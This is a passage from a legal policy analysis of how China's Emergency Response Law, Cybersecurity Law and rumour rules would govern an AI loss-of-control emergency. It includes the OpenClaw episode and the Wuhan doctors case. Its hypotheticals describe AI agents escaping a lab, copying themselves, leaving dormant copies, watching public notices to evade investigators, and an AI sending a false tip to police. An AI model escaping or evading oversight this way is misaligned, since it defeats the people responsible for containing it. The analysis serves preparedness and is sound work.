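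The police also have a claim to command, which a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law from January 2026 would strengthen. Article 4 of the draft would have the Ministry of Public Security lead the prevention and control of cybercrime. Article 2 would extend liability to foreign organisations that serve users in China, break the law and harm Chinese interests. A laboratory that offers no service in China may fall outside that wording, even if its AI agents have broken into a Chinese hospital. Article 2 also deals with legal liability, so it does little to settle who commands on the first day.

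### Networks that officials already manage from the centre

China has made exceptions to location-based command before, for events on networks. The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 shows why. The ransomware, which locked computers and displayed a demand for payment, reached about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, Chinese universities and Chinese government offices. By midday on 13 May, the national computer emergency response team had detected nearly 10,000 infected machines in China. A member of the team told China Central Television's *让互联网装上“安全网”* (2017) that the figure had reached about 35,000 by the next day. No county could have produced that count, because each could see only the machines in its own area.

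That November, the industry ministry published an emergency plan for incidents on public networks. It made an office led by the CAC and the ministry responsible for coordinating sector regulators and local authorities, according to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*. The ministry's later trial plan for data security incidents gives its own leading group on cybersecurity unified leadership of the response in the industrial and telecommunications sectors, under a national coordination mechanism. If the escaped agents stole data from a factory, that group could claim authority over part of the event while the CAC coordinated the rest.

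The ministry's 2017 guide to incidents in industrial control systems, such as the computers that open valves or run assembly lines in factories, sets out a more mixed arrangement. The company must respond immediately and can ask higher authorities for technical help. The ministry supervises and, when necessary, sends a team to command and coordinate at the scene.

This last arrangement is the most useful model for AI. Stopping an AI escape, like fixing a control-system failure, may require knowledge that only the operator has, so the company needs to start work before any official arrives. The comparison is weaker once the damage spreads, because a central team sent to a factory knows that the valves are there. For the escaped agents, the team might go first to the developer's office while the machines it needed to stop were more than a thousand kilometres away.

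### Central command or local first response

The main argument for central command from the start is that a national body has more information and can act across provinces. It can compare reports from five provinces, tell two data centres to disconnect their machines at the same time, and settle a dispute between Zhejiang and Guizhou. It is also less likely to protect one company for the sake of local tax revenue. Waiting for each level of government to admit that the event is beyond its capacity could take up the hours when the agents are easiest to stop.

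Central command also causes delays. A new national command body needs the approval of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and officials who expect orders from Beijing may stop making decisions themselves. If the central government handled every case of a misbehaving AI agent, the body in charge would spend most of its time on faults that a company's technicians could fix within hours. Beijing would also have to work through local governments anyway, because they have the people who can enter a building or help a hospital move patients.

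Waiting to coordinate a response can give an AI emergency time to grow, which is rarely a problem with floods. Suppose Guizhou is ready to disconnect its machines, but the central government tells it to wait three hours so that Inner Mongolia can act at the same moment. If the number of affected systems doubles every six hours, it will grow by about 40% during the wait. The delay may be worthwhile if copies of the AI in Inner Mongolia would otherwise use stolen passwords to get back into Guizhou, but not if officials are only waiting for a complete list of participants.

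It would be better to let local governments disconnect affected machines in their own areas without permission, provided they preserve the evidence and notify the central government immediately. A standing national body should take over decisions that affect several provinces once intrusions in two of them show similar technical traces, without waiting for proof of a common cause or a count of the losses. This body should be set up in advance, with staff on duty and a list of contacts at developers and data centres, because negotiating its membership during an emergency would delay the response.

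The CAC is the natural candidate to command the response in cybersecurity cases. To remove doubt about its authority, the State Council could issue an administrative regulation making the CAC responsible for AI events that cross provincial boundaries. This would bring those events within the third exception in Article 17. The regulation would need to use the word "command" (指挥) as well as "coordinate" (协调). Otherwise, a data centre manager in Guizhou who received conflicting instructions from the CAC and the provincial government could reasonably follow the province.

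## Powers to stop an AI system, compel information and investigate

Whichever government takes command will need legal authority to switch off machines, see the developer's records and make its engineers help. The Emergency Response Law provides all three, though its drafters had factories, roads and crowds in mind. The Cybersecurity Law adds powers over networks, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Most of the wording fits an AI system reasonably well once an emergency event has begun.

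| Action | Operative words | Where the text must stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an AI service | Article 73: halt "production or business activities that may cause the harm to expand" | The service must be adding to the harm |
| Shut a computing cluster | Article 73: "prohibit or restrict the use of relevant equipment and facilities" | Very little |
| Control a cluster's electricity | Article 74: "control" the supply of electricity in a specific area | The article covers only social safety events |
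| Obtain logs | Article 83: require "information needed for emergency handling and rescue" | A test result, when nobody yet needs rescuing |
| Require experts to help | Article 73: "require people with particular expertise to provide services" | Article 74 has no such power for social safety events |
| Take over machines | Articles 12 and 76: requisition "equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles" and other property | Model weights and passwords, which neither article mentions |
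| Restrict network traffic | Cybersecurity Law, Article 60: "restrictions on network communications" in "specified regions" | Agents spread over many regions |

### Halting services and machines

In the escaped-agents event, Article 73 would let the government in charge stop the developer's test and bar anyone from using the affected machines. Suspending the developer's public chatbot would be harder to justify, because it may be unrelated to the escape. Officials would need a reason to think the service was making things worse, for example that the agents were using the same servers or passwords as the chatbot.

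Article 73 mentions electricity only as a service to repair, while Article 74 gives the express power to control its supply. The difference hardly matters, since a ban on using the equipment has the same effect as cutting its power. Cutting the power is also a poor way to stop an agent, because data centres have backup generators and a sudden loss of power wipes a computer's working memory, which may hold the best record of what the agent was doing. Technicians would often do better to disconnect the machines from the network and leave them running.

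Article 10 also requires emergency measures to suit "the nature, degree and scope" of the harm an event may cause. If several measures are available, officials should choose one that best protects people's and organisations' rights and does less damage to others. Suppose the agents occupy 200 of the 10,000 servers in a Guizhou data centre. If the developer can identify the 200, officials should isolate only those and leave other customers' servers running. If nobody can identify them and the agents are still copying themselves, that narrower measure is unavailable, and closing the whole centre becomes defensible.

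Before an event begins, officials have weaker powers. During an orange or red warning, Article 67 lets them close places that the event might harm, which would cover a hospital's network room better than the data centre the agents came from. The National Plan also allows officials to suspend business and production during a warning, but only "in accordance with law", so they would still need a statute that authorises the suspension. For the pathogen-help event, they could try Article 33, which lets a county order precautions at a registered source of danger, if they accept that a model is one. They could also try Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires providers of network products to act immediately when they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks". A model's ability to help with pathogens isn't a network security defect, but it might count as one of the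 "other risks".

If a company defies an emergency order, the authorities first tell it to comply under Article 98 of the Emergency Response Law. They impose administrative penalties only if its refusal has serious consequences. This limits officials more when they need information than when they need to shut down machines, because they can enter a data centre and disconnect it over the owner's objections, but they can't force an unwilling engineer to explain how an agent works.

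### Logs, experts and borrowed machines

Article 83 is the main power to compel information. Governments at county level and above, and their departments, can demand the information they need for the response, within the limits of their legal duties. They must keep it strictly confidential. Companies have to comply unless another law provides otherwise, so a developer couldn't refuse merely because it had promised a customer secrecy in a contract.

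Authorities can't use the article to obtain records that nobody kept. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the slowest of the 2026 disclosures described earlier. But network logs mainly show which machines connected to each other and when. Investigators of an escaped agent would also want its instructions, the commands it ran and any record of its reasoning, which Article 23 doesn't mention.

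Article 83 also fits the pathogen-help event poorly. Officials would want the full test results, the name of the laboratory and a list of accounts that had downloaded the model. Until they decide that an emergency event has begun, the developer can argue that no emergency handling or rescue is under way that needs this information.

If officials treat the intrusion at the hospital as a social safety event, they lose the express power to call on experts. The police can partly make up for this by using Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. This duty applies to network operators, so it wouldn't clearly cover an independent researcher who understood the agents.

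Requisition applies to property that the government needs to use. A province might requisition a computing cluster to analyse thousands of log files, or take over an affected machine to examine it. Article 12 requires the government to return the property afterwards and to pay fair compensation for taking or damaging it. A company that only has to suspend its service has no equivalent claim under that article, although its losses could be larger. Article 89 requires local governments to draw up relief and compensation plans that take account of the emergency measures used, but it doesn't specify who must receive money. Developers that expect no compensation have more reason to contest a suspension order.

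### Powers over networks

The Cybersecurity Law provides a more precise power than Article 73 for most intrusions. Under Article 57, the authorities must require network operators to take technical and other measures after a cybersecurity incident to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. In the case of the escaped agents, an official could require the developer to cancel the agents' credentials and the victims to close the accounts the agents were using, without closing anyone's premises. Article 58 also lets provincial and national departments summon the head of a company whose network has had a security incident.

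Article 60 is much less targeted. It lets the State Council approve temporary restrictions on network communications in specified regions to protect national security and public order, or to deal with a major social safety event. A mayor can't use this power alone. The restrictions might keep agents in Guizhou from receiving instructions or sending copies elsewhere, but they could also cut off clinics, payment systems and the engineers trying to help from Hangzhou. The single hospital could disconnect itself from the internet, which would be faster and far less harmful. Neither step would necessarily stop an agent already running inside the region or the hospital.

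### OpenClaw in early 2026

China's response to the open-source agent OpenClaw is the closest it has come to testing official restraints on AI agents. OpenClaw can clear a user's inbox and check them in for flights, which requires unusually broad access to private data. According to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*, the industry ministry warned in February that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data breaches.

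On 10 March the national computer emergency response team issued its own alert, which warned that attackers could take control of the software, steal credentials or plant malicious plug-ins, and that users could lose data through accidental deletion (TechNode, *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). The team called the default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). It also noted that the big Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation.

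A day later, the ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. In the Chinese text on the news site Huanqiu, companies are to run the agent on a separate part of the network, give it only the permissions it needs, keep complete logs and have a person approve important actions. Later in March, the emergency response team and an industry association advised ordinary users to install the agent on dedicated devices or virtual machines, according to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026).

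One warning described something like loss of control. A national research centre for industrial information security wrote that OpenClaw could exceed its permissions on factory computers, ignore operators' legitimate commands and issue wrong ones (Huanqiu, *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*). The centre thought this could stop production lines, damage equipment and even cause accidents.

The actual restrictions were narrower. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some employers banned the software from office computers and from personal phones on the company network, while others required prior approval. Several told staff to declare existing installations for security checks and possible removal.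 *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the central bank also warned about AI in finance. Meanwhile, local governments, including those of Shenzhen and Wuxi, were offering startups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on OpenClaw.

There is no public sign that officials used the Emergency Response Law. They didn't need it, because the state can tell its own agencies and banks what to install, and it only advised everyone else. OpenClaw was also a popular product with known weaknesses, and officials had weeks to write guidance. The episode is good evidence that Chinese cyber authorities notice a risky agent and respond quickly by ordinary means, but it doesn't show how Article 73 would work against a private developer whose agents were already out of control. The most useful precedent may be the order to declare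 installations, since responders can't disconnect software they don't know about.

### What a loss-of-control response needs

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. Governments need a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Developers need escalation procedures that they practise regularly, and rapid, flexible containment measures. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

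China does well on some of this. Companies already have to report cybersecurity incidents, and Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider a similar requirement for AI. The powers above are wide enough for most containment measures, and the Cybersecurity Law requires the CAC to organise regular drills for cybersecurity incidents. China has the same gap in thresholds for starting an emergency response that Somani and colleagues found in general. They also want governments to share more information about computing resources. Without it, an official in Guizhou could have full authority to shut down the right machines but not know which ones they were.

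Legal powers also take longer to use than software takes to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. An accident, such as several agents driving each other into runaway behaviour, tends to stop when the connection between them is broken. The paper therefore recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" prepared in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. Because an adversarial system works against the response and adapts to it, the paper recommends that governments plan a series of increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

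The Emergency Response Law can accommodate both automatic shutdowns by developers and harsher measures by officials. Article 78 requires an organisation that has had an accident to control the source of danger immediately, and an automatic shutdown in the developer's own systems would be one way to do that. Article 73 gives officials the harsher measures, and Article 10 helps them decide which to use first. But none of these articles requires a developer to build a shutdown mechanism beforehand.

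An AI kill switch is difficult to build. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set itself the goal of fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. If a Chinese developer had such procedures and they worked, the escaped-agents event might end before any official read a report about it. If they failed, officials would need to know what the procedures had already switched off.

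### Where containment stops working

All of these powers assume that someone the authorities can reach controls the system. If a model's weights are public, the CAC could use Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law to make Chinese platforms delete the files and to have other institutions block copies from abroad. That article covers information prohibited by laws or administrative regulations, so officials would first have to find one that prohibits the weights. Download records might identify some of the people who already had copies, but a determined user could still get the model from someone else.

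This is a reason to direct emergency measures at the next step towards harm. If officials accepted that the pathogen-help event had begun, they could use their Article 73 power to take "other protective measures" and require suppliers of genetic material to check orders more carefully. Officials could enforce this because suppliers have addresses, staff and licences that can be revoked. The measure would also protect against people who used a different model or none.

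Copies of an AI system running abroad are harder to stop. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system across borders takes either international coordination or a violation of another country's sovereignty. Article 14 of the Emergency Response Law commits China to cooperating with foreign governments and international organisations on emergencies, but it can't compel an American laboratory to respond. The hospital's technicians could block the agents' connections, change passwords and restore records from backups, but they might have to do so again if the laboratory left its agents running.

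Shutdowns can also injure people. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include cutting off power and industrial production, which he would accept only to prevent a worse outcome. Much smaller shutdowns could also be dangerous. A hospital may depend on a model without knowing it, because its scheduling software supplier rents the model from another company. Officials could demand the developer's customer list under Article 83, but that list wouldn't include the hospital.

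Article 11 requires special and priority protection for groups that include patients who need prompt treatment. For an AI shutdown, a sensible reading is that officials should warn hospitals before disconnecting a widely used service, unless the delay would let the agents spread to more hospitals. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. The government can more easily switch off a dangerous system quickly if hospitals can work on paper for a day.

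If an event seriously disrupts the national economy, Article 75 allows the State Council to take further "safeguarding, control and other" emergency measures. If those measures are not enough, the separate law on states of emergency may apply.

### Ending the response and finding the cause

Article 86 has the government in charge end the response once it has "controlled *or* eliminated" the threat and harm. The National Plan's wording is "controlled *and* eliminated", though it also lets officials stop when their handling work is finished. The difference is trivial for a flood but could decide whether escaped AI agents come back. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, and that lifting containment before dealing with them would put responders back where they started. Under Article 86, officials could end the response while such copies remained.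 They would still have to take measures against secondary events, which would justify continued monitoring and a ban on reusing old passwords.

Under the plan, whoever starts a response also ends it (谁启动、谁终止). If each affected province had started its own response, Guizhou could reconnect its machines while Inner Mongolia was still looking for copies of the AI system. A joint command could prevent this by letting no province reconnect until all of them had finished their checks.

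After an emergency response, the government that led it conducts two reviews. Under Article 87, it immediately assesses the losses and plans the recovery. Under Article 92, it investigates its own response, establishing what happened and why, drawing lessons and proposing improvements. It reports on both reviews to the government above it, but neither article requires it to publish anything.

If an AI agent has gone through a hospital's records, its logs will contain personal information. Article 85 requires officials to destroy this information once the emergency work is over, but allows them to keep it as evidence or for an investigation after they assess whether this is lawful, necessary and secure. They should make this assessment before anyone deletes the logs, because the logs may be the only way to recognise a dormant copy of the agent six months later.

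For especially major events, section 3.4.2 of the National Plan provides a stronger check through the national investigation described earlier. The investigators also review the response, and their conclusions become the basis for compensation and punishment. They publish their findings "in accordance with relevant rules", which would allow them to describe how an agent escaped while withholding a software flaw that others could still exploit.

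An AI event could easily miss that threshold. In the earlier example, five companies lost a combined 22.5 million yuan to the escaped agents, which is a major incident on the CAC's scale, one grade below the threshold. The pathogen-help event might not count as an event at all, in which case Article 92 wouldn't apply either. Yet an escape that does little damage may reveal as much about a developer's safeguards as one that does a lot. The State Council could authorise a national investigation of any AI escape that crosses a provincial border, whatever the losses, and require a public account of the cause so that other developers learn about the flaw before their own agents find it.

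## Informing the public and policing rumours

Chinese law requires the government to publish information about an emergency promptly and forbids people from spreading false information about it. In the first hours of an AI emergency, officials would have to apply both rules before anyone knew which information was false.

### Who speaks, and when

Section 3.3.5 of the National Plan sets out the order for releasing information. The local Party committee, government and departments first publish brief information about the event. They then publish their initial findings and the measures they have taken, followed by updates as the response continues. The first press conference should normally take place within 24 hours.

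The plan doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. In the escaped-agents timeline, companies in five provinces have found intruders by hour 14. If the count starts then, officials would have to speak to reporters by hour 38. The developer would have matched its logs to the intrusions by that point, but the first loss figures wouldn't be available until hour 48.

Who informs the public depends partly on the event's grade. Local authorities release information about most events. If a major or especially major event causes heavy casualties or has a considerable effect on society, either the province or the central department leading the response releases it. In a national-level response, either the national command body organises the release of information, or the Party's Central Propaganda Department does so with the lead department.

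Under these rules, too many governments could issue accounts of the escaped-agents event. If officials judged each intrusion to be general, five counties could each publish a separate account describing an ordinary hacker. The district in Hangzhou might publish nothing because none of its networks had been harmed. It would be better for one national body to publish the facts about the intrusions as a whole, such as their cause and the number of victims, while local governments reported on local services.

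### The duty to publish and the role of the press

Article 7 of the Emergency Response Law requires governments and departments to promptly publish information about an emergency, along with their decisions, orders and measures. If they find false or incomplete information that may affect social stability or disrupt social and economic order, they must promptly publish accurate information to correct it. Under Article 95, officials who publish false information face disciplinary action if it has consequences.

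Article 8 requires governments to support news reporting and "supervision by public opinion" (舆论监督), the Chinese term for media scrutiny of those in power. It also requires news reports to be timely, accurate, objective and fair. An official of the legislature's legal affairs commission described these provisions as part of an effort to clarify how information is released, according to China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024).

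Legislators strengthened this part of the law during drafting. Wei's comparison shows that the 2021 draft had no duty to support reporting. The 2023 draft added one but limited media scrutiny to violations of emergency law, and the final text dropped that limit. Legislators also removed a clause on keeping state secrets and work secrets, although the separate secrecy law still applies.

Article 8 supports journalists, but it also tells governments to "guide" the media. Article 66 requires a government that has announced a warning period to publish forecasts and assessments regularly and to "manage" reporting on them. If a newspaper had found the Hangzhou developer before officials did, it could cite Article 8 in support of publishing, but during a warning period officials could cite Article 66 to hold the story back.

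### What counts as a punishable rumour

Article 7 also forbids anyone from fabricating false information about an emergency or deliberately spreading it. The word "deliberately" was missing from the 2021 draft, which would have covered people who passed on a false report in good faith. Three laws provide the main penalties.

| Provision | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, Article 97 | Fabricating and spreading false information about an emergency, or spreading it knowing that it is false | A warning and an order to correct it; suspension of business or loss of licences if the consequences are serious |
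| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Article 29 | Intentionally spreading rumours, or falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies, to disturb public order | Up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Criminal Law, Article 291-1 | Fabricating a false danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spreading it through the media or online, or knowingly spreading one, where this seriously disrupts social order | Up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious |

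The revised public security law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) explains the old offence, in Article 25, in connection with the Wuhan doctors. The revision put "intentionally" before "spreading rumours", added disasters to the list and doubled the maximum fine.

A false claim that AI agents had shut down a city's hospitals would probably count as a false "danger" (险情) under the Criminal Law. A false claim that a developer had hidden a bad test result fits less well, because it concerns a company's conduct. Prosecutors might instead charge the person with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vaguer public-order offence that a 2013 judicial interpretation extended to false information online.

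Intent is easy to prove when someone has invented the facts. After a 4.4-magnitude earthquake in Yunnan in October 2025, a man posted that 4 people had died and 24 were injured. According to the police account on Huanqiu, he admitted making up the figures to attract viewers, and police fined him 300 yuan. Courts can be much harsher. China Daily's *Courts step up fight against outbreak related crime* reports that in February 2020 a Beijing court sentenced a defendant to eight months in jail over falsified information about how the coronavirus was spreading.

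A person who forwards a message is harder to judge. A Chinese law article, *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案* (2024), argues that criminal law should apply only if the person actually knew the message was false. Carelessness would not be enough, and neither would a rumour that causes no disorder outside the internet. The article would also limit punishable rumours to statements of fact, so an engineer who wrongly predicted that an agent would reach hospitals by morning would not have committed a crime. This is a scholar's proposal, however, and police dealing with minor cases don't have to prove a crime.

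### The Wuhan doctors

The best-known Chinese case about rumours in an emergency concerns Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan. At 17:43 on 30 December 2019, he told a group of former classmates on WeChat that seven people linked to a seafood market had confirmed SARS. He attached a laboratory result and a short video of a lung scan. An hour later he corrected himself, writing that the infection was a coronavirus whose type was still being determined. He asked the group not to pass the messages on, but screenshots spread widely.

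The city's health commission said in a public notice the next day that investigators had found no clear evidence of transmission between people and no infected medical staff. Police used this notice, along with the laws on infectious diseases and public security, when they investigated people who had posted about SARS. On 3 January they had Li sign a letter of reprimand. He caught the virus at work and died on 7 February.

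The national anti-corruption agency investigated and found that Li had not meant to disturb public order, though he had forwarded partly inaccurate messages without checking them (Xinhua, 2020). The agency still called the reprimand improper and found fault with the procedure. It recommended that the police withdraw the reprimand and hold those responsible to account.

At the time, police applied a much lower standard than intent. In early January they announced that they had punished eight people for posting or forwarding false information "without verification", according to an Agence France-Presse report quoted in Poynter's *China arrested 8 for spreading ‘hoaxes’*. They later said that they had only "educated and criticized" the eight. The Library of Congress explains that the public security law then in force listed warnings, fines, detention and the loss of licences as penalties, but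 not reprimands. The Supreme People's Court appeared to have held that a reprimand was therefore not a penalty and that nobody could challenge it in court, so this mild measure could silence people and leave them with no obvious remedy.

On 28 January 2020 the court's social media account published an article by a judge, which Quartz describes as neither a ruling nor an official statement. The judge thought Wuhan might have been better protected if people had believed the SARS rumour and started wearing masks. He proposed tolerating inaccurate information if it was basically true, the people spreading it had no malice, and it caused no serious harm. He still wanted criminal penalties for people who deliberately inflated death tolls to cause panic or recklessly attacked the national government's handling of an epidemic.

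Some people read the article as a court decision that cleared the eight. Guobin Yang, a scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in Penn Today's *How the coronavirus has tested China's system of information control* that even on that generous reading, public security officials still decide what counts as a rumour.

The most important problem for AI is that the police judged the doctors' messages against an official notice, which turned out to be misleading on the question that mattered most. Li was wrong about the name of the virus but right that people needed to protect themselves. If the first notice about the escaped agents wrongly blamed a criminal gang, an engineer who posted that an AI system was responsible would be telling the truth but contradicting the government.

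### Authorisation in Wuhan and press conferences in Tianjin

On 27 January 2020, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on national television that the city had disclosed information too late. He said a local government needed authorisation to release information about an infectious disease, according to China Daily's *Wuhan mayor says will resign if it helps control outbreak*. He also offered to resign over the decision to lock down the city, as Caixin's *Wuhan Mayor Offers to Resign Over Coronavirus Response* (2020) reports.

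Zhou's point had some basis in law, because the infectious disease law of the time gave the national health authorities the power to publish epidemic information and let them delegate that power to the provinces. But this explains only part of the delay. The city's health commission had been publishing notices since 31 December, and could have said in them that it had not ruled out transmission between people.

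Article 7 now puts the duty to publish on the "relevant" governments and departments and doesn't mention authorisation. But the National Plan says local authorities should publish "according to regulations" (按规定), and those regulations can still require approval. A mayor dealing with an AI event could therefore still say, as Zhou did, that publishing required authorisation. The simplest remedy would be to approve a basic notice in advance, leaving officials to fill in only the time, the services affected and the safety advice.

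Tianjin's officials held their first press conference the afternoon after the warehouse explosion of August 2015, within the 24 hours that the National Plan now allows, but they weren't ready for questions. Television channels cut away from the live broadcast when reporters began asking them. At a later conference, a city propaganda official could not say who was coordinating the rescue and promised to find out.

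Li Keqiang, then the Premier, told officials in Tianjin that rumours would spread if authoritative information came too late. Meanwhile, the CAC had punished 50 websites for spreading rumours about the explosion. The State Council's investigators later criticised the city for failing to release information promptly and effectively. A deadline can make officials hold a press conference, but the Tianjin conferences would have gone better if the speakers had known who was in command and had been willing to say what they didn't know.

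### Uncertain facts, outside experts and dangerous details

Officials may not be the first to know about an AI event or to announce it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its platform four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In the escaped-agents event, a victim, a data centre operator or a security researcher could go public before the government had connected the intrusions.

In China, only the government may publish certain early warnings, such as earthquake forecasts. It has no such monopoly on warnings about AI risks, but the law limits the technical details that researchers can publish. The Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities or intrusions to follow national rules. Rules from 2021 generally forbid publishing a software vulnerability before the supplier has a fix. A researcher could probably announce that AI agents had escaped,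 but not explain how they used an unpatched flaw to do it.

That restriction is reasonable, because a detailed account could help imitators. In the pathogen-help event, officials should withhold both the model's name and the questions that produced the dangerous answers. Article 7 requires them to publish "relevant information", which allows them to omit these details.

Escaped agents with internet access might read the public notice. If it listed the accounts that investigators were watching, the agents could switch to others. The CAC should send such details directly to network operators and limit the public notice to advice that remains useful even if the agents see it.

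In the foreign-agents event, the hospital's patients urgently need to know which departments are open and whether to bring their own records. An early statement blaming an American laboratory or a foreign spy agency would not help them and would be difficult to take back.

### AI-made fakes during an AI event

Officials already face AI-made fakes during ordinary disasters. After a 5.0-magnitude earthquake in Kuqa, Xinjiang, some accounts used AI to make pictures of collapsed houses, according to the official rumour-refuting platform's review of February 2025. Other people used it to invent school fires in three provinces. By July 2026 the authorities had detained 4 people and penalised 23 others over AI-made flood videos and images. The OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that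 the fakes caused panic and disrupted the emergency response in several provinces.

A local official can disprove a rumour of a school fire by visiting the school, but few people could check a supposed screenshot of escaped AI agents' plans, and even experts might need the developer's logs. A fake government notice could do more damage, for example by telling hospitals to install a "repair" that gave the agents access to their systems. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but people who want to deceive others can remove them.

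The agents might also produce false information, like the Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Article 7 forbids "any organisation or individual" to fabricate false information, and an agent is neither. Its developer would be responsible only if someone there had knowingly taken part. Rumour offences therefore offer little protection, so officials would have to rely on quick corrections and a channel that people already trust.

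### A first notice for the escaped-agents event

Chinese authorities have issued good short notices in other emergencies. In June 2025, after floodwater washed mining waste into a river upstream, people online claimed that the water in Zhaoqing and Yunfu was undrinkable. Both cities replied that their water still met the drinking standard and that they had started a level-three response and stepped up testing, according to Huanqiu's *今日辟谣(2025年6月27日)* (2025). They could be that definite because they had tested the water. Nobody could test for the escaped agents in the same way, so officials would need to be more open in their first notice about what they didn't know.

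The example notice below assumes that the agents escaped at midnight, that the CAC speaks for all the provinces, and that it publishes the notice at hour 16, two hours after companies in the last four provinces found intruders.

> **Notice No. 1 on network intrusions in five provinces**
>
> Between 06:00 and 14:00 today, companies in five provinces found intruders in their computer systems. The intrusions have similar technical traces and may have the same cause.
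>
> Investigators do not yet know the cause. The possibilities include criminal hackers and an AI system acting without human direction. They also do not know what the companies have lost. No hospital or public utility has reported an interruption.
>
> The affected companies are isolating their systems. The CAC has alerted network operators in every province.
>
> Companies should look for unfamiliar accounts and programs, change administrator passwords, keep their logs, and report anything unusual to 12387. Other people do not need to do anything at present. No official will ask you for a password or a payment.
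>
> The CAC will publish the next notice on its website at 20:00, even if it has nothing new to report, and state television will read it out. If any part of this notice proves wrong, the CAC will correct it there.
>
> Cyberspace Administration of China, 16:00

Mentioning AI as an unconfirmed possibility would alarm some readers. But leaving it out would encourage companies to look only for a human attacker, and would make a correct rumour about AI seem to contradict the government. The notice doesn't name the developer because at hour 16 nobody has connected it with the intrusions. Once the developer has matched its logs to the intrusions at hour 30, the CAC should name it, since its customers need to check their systems.

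The fixed time for the next notice helps people recognise fakes. If an "urgent official notice" appeared at 18:30 on an unfamiliar account, they would have reason to doubt it. The CAC could still publish early in a real emergency, provided it used the same website and television channel.

### Central control or open early warning

Central control of public statements prevents contradictory advice. Suppose officials in Guizhou told companies to switch off affected machines while officials in Zhejiang told them to leave the machines running to preserve evidence. A company with offices in both provinces wouldn't know what to do. A single body can also keep dangerous details out of announcements and prevent one county's guess about stolen money from causing a bank run.

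The drawback is that one mistake, or one decision to stay silent, affects everyone. The economist Xu Chenggang (2020) argues in an essay on the Wuhan outbreak that extreme centralisation was the root cause of the concealment and delay. He writes that the city's health commission forbade hospitals to release information about treatment on 30 December 2019 and published a misleading notice the next day. A compilation of press directives on DocumentCloud, whose origin is unconfirmed, includes one from 4 January that told the media to follow official information and not to link the outbreak to SARS. If it is genuine, journalists had little chance to correct the city's mistake.

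Open warnings are especially valuable when people can use them to protect themselves. A company in a sixth province could change its passwords an hour after reading a researcher's post, long before five provincial offices had agreed on a statement. If the post proved wrong, the company would have lost an afternoon's work. The case for openness is weaker for a claim that the agents had emptied bank accounts, which could do much more harm if it were false.

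Punishing honest mistakes would deter many useful warnings. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system is behind the intrusions. Officials would want to hear that. But if police punished every unverified post that turned out to be wrong, the researcher would face a 40% chance of punishment for posting and might wait for proof that only the developer could provide.

One official source should publish the shared facts, but other people should still be free to give warnings. Police should not act against people who state what they saw and how sure they are, avoid details that would help an attacker, and correct themselves when better evidence appears. The revised laws already support this by requiring intent or knowledge, but that may not be enough, since Wuhan's police also had a law that mentioned intent. A published instruction to local police would make the protection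 more credible. It could require them to consult the CAC's technical staff before acting on an alleged rumour about an AI event, and forbid them to treat a post as false merely because it differs from an official notice.

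## Moving from emergency response to a state of emergency

If ordinary powers can't contain an AI event, the central authorities can put an area under a state of emergency (紧急状态), a separate condition that the constitution provides for. China had never declared one as of August 2022, according to NPC Observer's *“State of Emergency” and Enforcement of China’s “Zero-Covid” Policy* (2022).

A state of emergency is different from a level-one response, which a province or city can start under its own emergency plan, using powers it already has. Eva Pils, a scholar of Chinese law, notes in Verfassungsblog's *China's Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) that 31 provincial-level regions were at the highest level of public health response by 30 January 2020; none of them was under a state of emergency.

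### The conditions in Article 103

Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law sets four conditions:

1. An especially major event has occurred.
2. It poses a major threat to people's lives and property, national security, public security, the environment or social order.
3. The emergency measures in this law and in other laws and regulations can't eliminate, effectively control or reduce its serious social harm.
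4. The situation requires a state of emergency.

The NPC Standing Committee or the State Council then decides, following the constitution and other relevant laws.

The first condition excludes events that have not yet happened. A test result showing that a public model helps with a pathogen would not meet it, however worrying, because no especially major event has occurred. The second condition is easier to meet because a major threat to any one of the listed interests is enough.

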